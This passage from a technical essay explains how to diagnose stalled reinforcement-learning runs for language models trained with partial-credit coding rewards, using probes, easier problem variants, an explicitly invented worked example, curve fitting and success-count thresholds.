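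The cancellation in the invented group seems to be common in practice. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), the update pushed up at least one program with a fundamentally wrong approach and pushed down at least one that needed only small fixes. The scores were part of the problem. In the 116 of 318 groups mentioned earlier, an unhelpful program outscored every helpful one. Both counts depend on a judge model's labels, and a group of 16 rollouts can easily contain one conflicting pair. The near-zero $\Delta$ is stronger evidence because it doesn't use the labels.

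Probing a stalled run takes little compute. The 392 groups contain 6,272 rollouts, about as many as six of Li and colleagues' training steps, and the rollouts may already be in the log. A clearly positive $\Delta$ on most problems is a reason to continue with partial reward. If $\Delta$ is clearly negative on most problems, the updates are working against the reference solution. This supports the theory's account of a plateau, especially if heavy sampling also shows that full solutions are disappearing.

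There are several ways for the probe to mislead:

- The policy may be moving towards a different full solution from the one in the probe. Using several references that rely on different methods reduces this risk.
- $\Delta$ can rise because the policy is learning the layout of an answer and not the method. A wrong program in the same style as the reference makes a good comparison, since its probability should rise less.
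- The probe uses one problem at a time, but a real step combines updates from many problems. It therefore misses whatever the policy learns about this problem from the others. Applying a whole batch's update and then measuring $\Delta$ would include that.

Either a plateau or a problem that is too hard could produce a value near zero. Such a value also doesn't rule out a late jump. Li and colleagues point out that the effects of many steps may add up in ways that one step can't show, and they probed only one early checkpoint.

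### Adding easier versions of the problem

The last experiment changes the training problems but not the reward. The clearest example is *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, in which easier samples rescued a run that had never earned a reward. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, where several branches lead out from a central node, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version has ten branches with ten nodes each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path.

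Three methods meant to help in such cases also failed. One trains for the best of several attempts to encourage variety. The other two, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, give credit to individual steps of reasoning. VinePPO estimates the value of a step by sampling continuations before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. When every continuation fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit, so the method provides no more signal than a binary reward. Progress Rewards uses a different model to write the continuations. The study tried models that solved 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, so many steps did get credit, but the policy still learned nothing useful and often degenerated into repetition.

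Replacing half of the training data with graphs of five branches and five nodes was enough for the model to learn the hard task with ordinary outcome rewards. The choice of easier version was crucial:

| Easier graphs in the mix | Result on the hard graphs | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5 nodes each | Learned | To search branches in a way that carried over |
| 2 branches, 5 nodes each | Not learned | Often to try two branches and then answer |
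| 5 branches, 2 nodes each | Not learned | To look up the answer directly in the list of connections |
| All three | Learned | To solve every version in the mix |

In the two failed mixes, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the policy solved the easy half and none of the hard half. That curve looks like partial credit, although every reward was 0 or 1.

An easier version therefore has to require the same method as the hard one. For the pair-counting problem, short lists would be a bad choice because a program that checks every pair can solve them. A better version would keep the long lists and the time limit but supply the code that reads the input, or ask only whether a matching pair exists. The graph study recommends including all the easier versions when it is unclear which will help. Each of its runs took at most 24 hours on four H100 processors, so one run and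 a control would take up to 192 processor-hours for a model of that size.

Adding easy problems can also hurt performance on hard ones. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, adding 256 easier mathematics problems lowered pass@1 on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training tends to keep improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't. When they trained on one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one much more than a closely related one did. The graph versions all came from one generator and required similar skills, whereas the mathematics problems were chosen by success rate. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, and it fits the HAS experiments, in which one preparatory puzzle family helped and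 another of similar difficulty did not.

If training on easier versions leads the model to full solutions, the original problem was learnable. That doesn't show that partial credit caused the plateau, since the graph policy had been stuck with no partial credit available. If training on easier versions doesn't work, they may have been too easy, too different from the original or too numerous, and the model may still be able to learn the problem from a better mix.

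When nobody can construct easier versions of a problem, fine-tuning on worked solutions is an alternative. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention in a blog post about the graph study that fine-tuning on successful examples from a stronger model helped on their task. But when Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on full reference solutions to their hard problems, it reached a pass@1 of only 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and did worse than the untrained model on both competition benchmarks. A failure after fine-tuning may therefore be due to damage from the worked solutions rather than the difficulty of the problem.

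## A diagnosis worked through with numbers

Suppose a team trains a model with GRPO and partial reward on 240 coding problems. The run and the results of every check on it are invented. Like the pair-counting problem, each problem has ten tests, including three large ones that only an efficient program finishes in time. Each step uses 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the run covers the whole set every five steps. Over 300 steps, the average partial score rises from 0.35 to 0.68, while the full-solve rate stays near 0.5%, or about four full solutions per step.

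Almost all of the rise comes from failures, whose average score went from 0.347 to 0.678, just below the 0.7 that a slow but correct program gets.

Before checking anything, the team writes down, as a percentage, how likely it thinks each of the four explanations is. It gives genuine difficulty the highest percentage, because Li and colleagues found many more coding problems that went unsolved with either reward than problems on which the choice of reward mattered. After each check, the team multiplies each percentage by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the four percentages to add up to 100. Those probabilities are judgements, and another team might choose different ones.

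| After | Plateau | Genuine difficulty | Late jump | Faulty setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two curves | 20 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Checker and token limit | 25 | 50 | 19 | 6 |
| Split by problem | 65 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Counting attempts | 76 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| pass@k, misread | 38 | 16 | 43 | 3 |
| pass@k, corrected | 76 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Change of reward | 96 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### Checks that need no training

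When the solve rate is flat but the reward is non-zero, Verma recommends first asking whether the model can solve the task at all. Answering that can take a lot of resources, so this team starts with the checker. During training, it runs one correct program per problem through the checker. Six programs fail because a test has the wrong expected answer. The team repairs those tests and regrades the old rollouts for the six problems, but finds no full solutions among them.

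The token limit was never a big factor either. In the first pass through the problems, it cut off 115 of 3,840 rollouts. When the team continued those rollouts to twice the limit, one became a full solution, about the same rate as for the other rollouts.

Next, the team splits the full-solve rate by problem and compares the first 25 steps with the last 25. Both periods contain 96 full solutions. The early ones are spread over 48 problems, but 76 of the late ones come from a single problem that the policy now solves nearly every time. On the other 239 problems, the count has fallen from 94 to 20. The overall rate stayed flat because the large gain on one problem offset small losses on many others.

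The team estimates the probability of such a fall at 60% on a plateau, 10% under genuine difficulty, 10% before a late jump, and 20% with a faulty setup. The plateau had a probability of 25% before this evidence, so its share is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ out of a total of 0.23 for all four explanations, which raises its probability to 65%. From here on, the percentages apply only to problems that the policy solved at least occasionally. For the rest, genuine difficulty is still the most likely explanation.

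The team counts attempts on the 239 problems by timing each program on inputs of increasing size. The attempt rate has dropped from 25% to 5%, while success per attempt has stayed at about 2%. If the policy had stopped making only hopeless attempts, success per attempt would have risen about fivefold, so it must have stopped making promising ones too. This raises the probability of a plateau only to 76%, because partial reward also discourages attempts at problems that really are too hard.

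### A pass@k comparison that misleads

The team then picks 60 of the 239 problems at random and samples 256 rollouts for each, from both the starting model and the current policy.

| | Starting model | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions, first grading | 160 | 420 |
| pass@64, first grading | 27% | 36% |
| Full solutions, regraded | 75 | 15 |
| pass@64, regraded | 18% | 6% |

In the first grading, the current policy produces more than twice as many full solutions as the model it started from. That makes a late jump the most likely explanation, so it would be sensible to let the run continue.

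But 420 full solutions in 15,360 rollouts is a rate of 2.7%, while the training log shows about 0.1% for the same policy on these kinds of problems. When the team applies its timing rule to the 420 programs, it finds that 405 use brute force. The rates differ because the team graded the samples on an idle machine, where a tightly written slow program just finishes the large tests within the time limit. During training, the checker runs hundreds of programs at once, and the same program times out. Efficient programs finish well within the limit in either case.

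Regrading under the training load reverses the result. The team returns its estimate for the plateau to 76% but doesn't raise it further, because the corrected comparison mostly repeats what the split by problem had already shown.

### Changing the reward

The remaining questions are whether binary reward would teach the full solutions and which checkpoint to start from. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a way to choose. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but the player should switch to another tool after the key fails a few times. They varied how often the models saw this switch during that training, then trained them further with binary reward. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them.

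The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups containing at least one rollout that switches and wins, calculated before reinforcement learning began. Runs with about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance was 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80.

If the success rates in the invented run stayed constant, 150 steps from the starting model would produce about 500 groups containing a full solution, compared with about 110 from the current policy. The count per technique also matters, because a success with a lookup table may not help on a problem that needs binary search. If the problems call for ten techniques in equal numbers, the starting model would produce about 50 successful groups per technique and the current policy only 11, so the team goes back to the starting model.

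It trains two copies with binary reward and one with partial reward for 150 steps each. The first 150 steps of the original run serve as another control. At the speed of the HAS runs, the three copies take about 520 processor-hours in total, 1.5 times as many as the original 300 steps took.

On the 239 problems, the binary copies reach full-solve rates of 7.1% and 5.8%, while both partial-reward runs end at 0.2%. Partial credit was keeping the full-solve rate low, at least on the problems the policy could sometimes solve. The team stops the original run and continues the better binary copy.

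That copy has improved on 39 of the 48 problems with early successes, but on only 9 of the other 192. The team tests 30 of the 183 problems that are still unsolved by giving the starting model the opening part of a correct solution. The model solves four of the 30 at least once in 64 tries when given a quarter of the solution, and 13 when given three quarters. Most of the unsolved problems are probably too hard for this model, so the team looks for easier ones that use the same techniques.

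### The expected reading of each signal

Cells marked E rest on a published experiment with language models. The others rest on reasoning.

| Signal | Partial-credit plateau | Genuine difficulty | Late jump to come | Faulty setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial score | Rises, then levels off (E) | Rises a little, then levels off (E) | Rises, then levels off (E) | Can rise normally |
| Full-solve rate on fixed problems | Falls if it was above zero (E) | Zero throughout (E) | Near zero for a long time (E) | Delayed, stuck or collapsing (E) |
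| Attempt rate | Falls | Falls if failed attempts score badly | Steady or rising | Falls if the token limit cuts off attempts |
| Success per attempt | Steady or rising | Near zero | Rising from a very low level | Zero if a test is broken |
| pass@k, new checkpoint against old | Lower | Zero at both | Slightly higher | Zero at both if a test is broken |
| Truncated rollouts | Few, or fewer than before | Many, and they fail when continued | No fixed pattern | Many at some point (E) |
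| Zero-variance groups | Many at one middle score | Many at one middle score | Many at zero after a switch to binary reward | Many at full reward if the checker is too lenient (E) |
| Binary reward from an early checkpoint | Some runs learn full solutions (E) | No change | Can stay flat for hundreds of steps (E) | No change until someone repairs the fault |

Most of the marks in the middle columns come from Sun and colleagues' HAS and PREPEND puzzles, and most of the marks for a plateau come from Shang and colleagues' two-constraint experiment. The exception is the fall in the full-solve rate, which comes from the mathematics run in which the policy learned to write one correct step and stop.

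The rows for attempts have no marks because nobody seems to have published attempt rates throughout training. The pass@k row has none either, because Li and colleagues compared two rewards rather than two checkpoints.

The main evidence on faulty setups is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which describes training with deliberate errors in the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, training was only delayed, since the policy first unlearned the format that caused the rejections. When it accepted answers that were merely close to correct, training stalled at a suboptimal level. By about step 50, nearly every rollout earned the reward, so the groups provided little further training signal. Training levelled off too early when the checker wrongly rewarded the keyword "Certainly", and collapsed when it rewarded "python". A faulty setup can therefore produce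 curves like those expected under several other explanations.

The truncation threshold comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), where the baseline became unstable once the length limit cut off more than 10% of responses.

### Why a fitted curve can't foresee a jump

A team that wants to know how long to wait may try to extend the curve it has. Khatri and colleagues did this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

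$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the success rate at which the curve levels off. The run makes half of its total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is.

The method can predict the final success rate accurately. In their largest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and then trained for 50,000 more. The fitted value of $A$ was 0.645, and the success rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same period predicted a final success rate of 100%. They estimated a margin of error of 0.02 for $A$ from its spread across three repeated runs of the recipe.

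Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the sigmoid against a formula that never levels off, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued training to step 350. The two fits were often almost identical up to step 200. After that, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the formula that never levels off, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. The early part of a smoothly rising curve may therefore not show whether it is about to level off.

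A flat full-solve rate constrains the fit far less. Suppose one curve stays at 0.5% permanently, while another has the same $R_0$ but $A$ is 100%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 750 steps and $B$ is 12. At step 300, the second curve is higher by less than 0.002 percentage points, or one extra full solution every 78 steps, so no fit to the first 300 steps could tell the two apart. The second curve then reaches 7% at step 600, 50% at step 750 and 90% at step 900.

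Setting $B$ to 12 makes the curve unusually steep. In the 100,000-hour run, $B$ was about 1.7, and with that value and the same midpoint, the full-solve rate would be about 18% by step 300. A flat stretch therefore rules out a gradual rise of the usual kind, but a fit's prediction of no rise at all depends on the assumption that any rise would be gradual. Khatri and colleagues also normally leave the first 1,500 processor-hours out of their fits, partly because less stable runs often level off prematurely in that period or stray from the curve.

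Fitting a sigmoid to the partial score doesn't help predict whether the policy will discover the fast programs. In the invented run, the fit would probably predict a final score near 0.7, which would be accurate only if the policy keeps writing slow programs.

### Counting successes to decide how long to wait

Steps are a poor measure of how long to wait, because 100 steps may contain hundreds of full solutions or none. The results of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest counting groups that contain a success instead. With 768 rollouts per step and a success rate of 0.01%, it takes about 456 steps to collect 35 such groups. That is close to the length of the flat stretch on HAS, but probably by coincidence, since we know only that the success rate there was below 1%. At a rate of 0.001%, it would take more than 4,500 steps, and using easier problems or a better starting point would almost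 certainly take less compute.

The count should be of groups with at least one success, not of successful rollouts, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of rollouts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when groups had 4 or 16 rollouts, but only 1 of 10 did when groups had 256. A repeated problem counts as a new group. Going through the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10.

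Continuing a run is also usually better than restarting it. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split a fixed budget into eight fresh starts, at least one start learned the switch in only 3 of 10 repetitions, compared with 9 of 10 when they used the whole budget on one run. This applies to runs with binary reward that haven't yet succeeded. In the invented run, partial reward had already made full solutions rarer, so going back was worthwhile.

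The thresholds may not carry over to larger models. The models tested had at most 85 million parameters, and all the puzzles depended on one shared skill. The thresholds also vary with the training recipe. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, raised the number of groups needed by about half, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. This count applies only to binary reward. In the invented run, hundreds of groups contained a full solution, but the run still got worse because partial reward was also reinforcing the slow programs.

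Given those limits, a team can set a stopping rule before it switches to binary reward. For example, it could wait until each technique has 120 groups with a success, which is 1.5 times the 90% figure, and stop if the full-solve rate hasn't risen by then.

Looking inside the model might give an earlier answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, describes measures that reveal gradual progress during a flat stretch in small networks. But researchers typically derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so they aren't available during training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more practical case, with one good and one stalled run on the board game Diplomacy. An internal feature separated the runs at batch 6, three batches before their rewards did. A single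 pair of runs can't show how often such a feature would raise a false alarm.

### Measuring how reliable a signal is

The closest test so far, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), had discouraging results. It measured whether curve-fitting methods and large language models could tell 100 failing training runs from 200 healthy ones before the failures happened. When a failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The curve-fitting methods did no better than guessing.

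When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, not counting a simple threshold that did better but used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the failures. If 20 out of 100 runs were going to fail, a monitor that caught 41% would flag about 8 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 healthy runs, so about two out of three alarms would be false.

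Those were failures of many kinds, in which partial credit may have had no role. To measure how well a signal identifies a partial-credit plateau, researchers would need runs whose true explanation they already know, which means building the tasks for the purpose:

- **Tasks with a trap.** A slow program passes seven of ten tests, as in the pair-counting problem. A task qualifies only if the same starting model fails to learn it under partial reward but does learn it when slow programs earn nothing.
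- **Unsolvable tasks.** The prompt leaves out a number that the program needs for three of the tests, so the policy can pass seven and has no way of working out the rest.
- **Learnable tasks.** Earlier runs with the same model and partial reward mastered them, in some cases only after a long flat stretch.

All three kinds of task should produce similar partial scores early on, or a signal could do well just by tracking the type of task. The researchers would cut off every log at the same step, before any jump, and use half the tasks to choose the signal's threshold. On the other half, they would count how many traps the signal missed and how many other tasks it wrongly flagged as traps.

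No published study seems to have done this, but parts of the design exist. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* supplies runs with known checker faults, which could serve as a fourth kind of task. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with simple control tasks instead of language models. On a pendulum task, 255 runs with deliberate faults passed both checks on their curves. Five of these ended more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs, but there were only 13 fault-free runs, so chance could also explain that.

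Such a study would need a fair number of tasks. If a signal detected 15 of 20 traps and wrongly flagged 3 of 40 other tasks, its detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. Its false-alarm rate would be 7.5%, with an interval from about 2% to 20%. Narrowing the detection rate's interval to plus or minus ten percentage points would take about 70 traps. Repeated runs on one task wouldn't count as separate traps, because they share that task's peculiarities.

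The value of an alarm would still depend on how common plateaus are. If plateaus caused 10 of every 100 stalled runs, a signal with those two rates would flag seven or eight of those 10 runs and about seven of the other 90, so roughly half of its alarms would be right.
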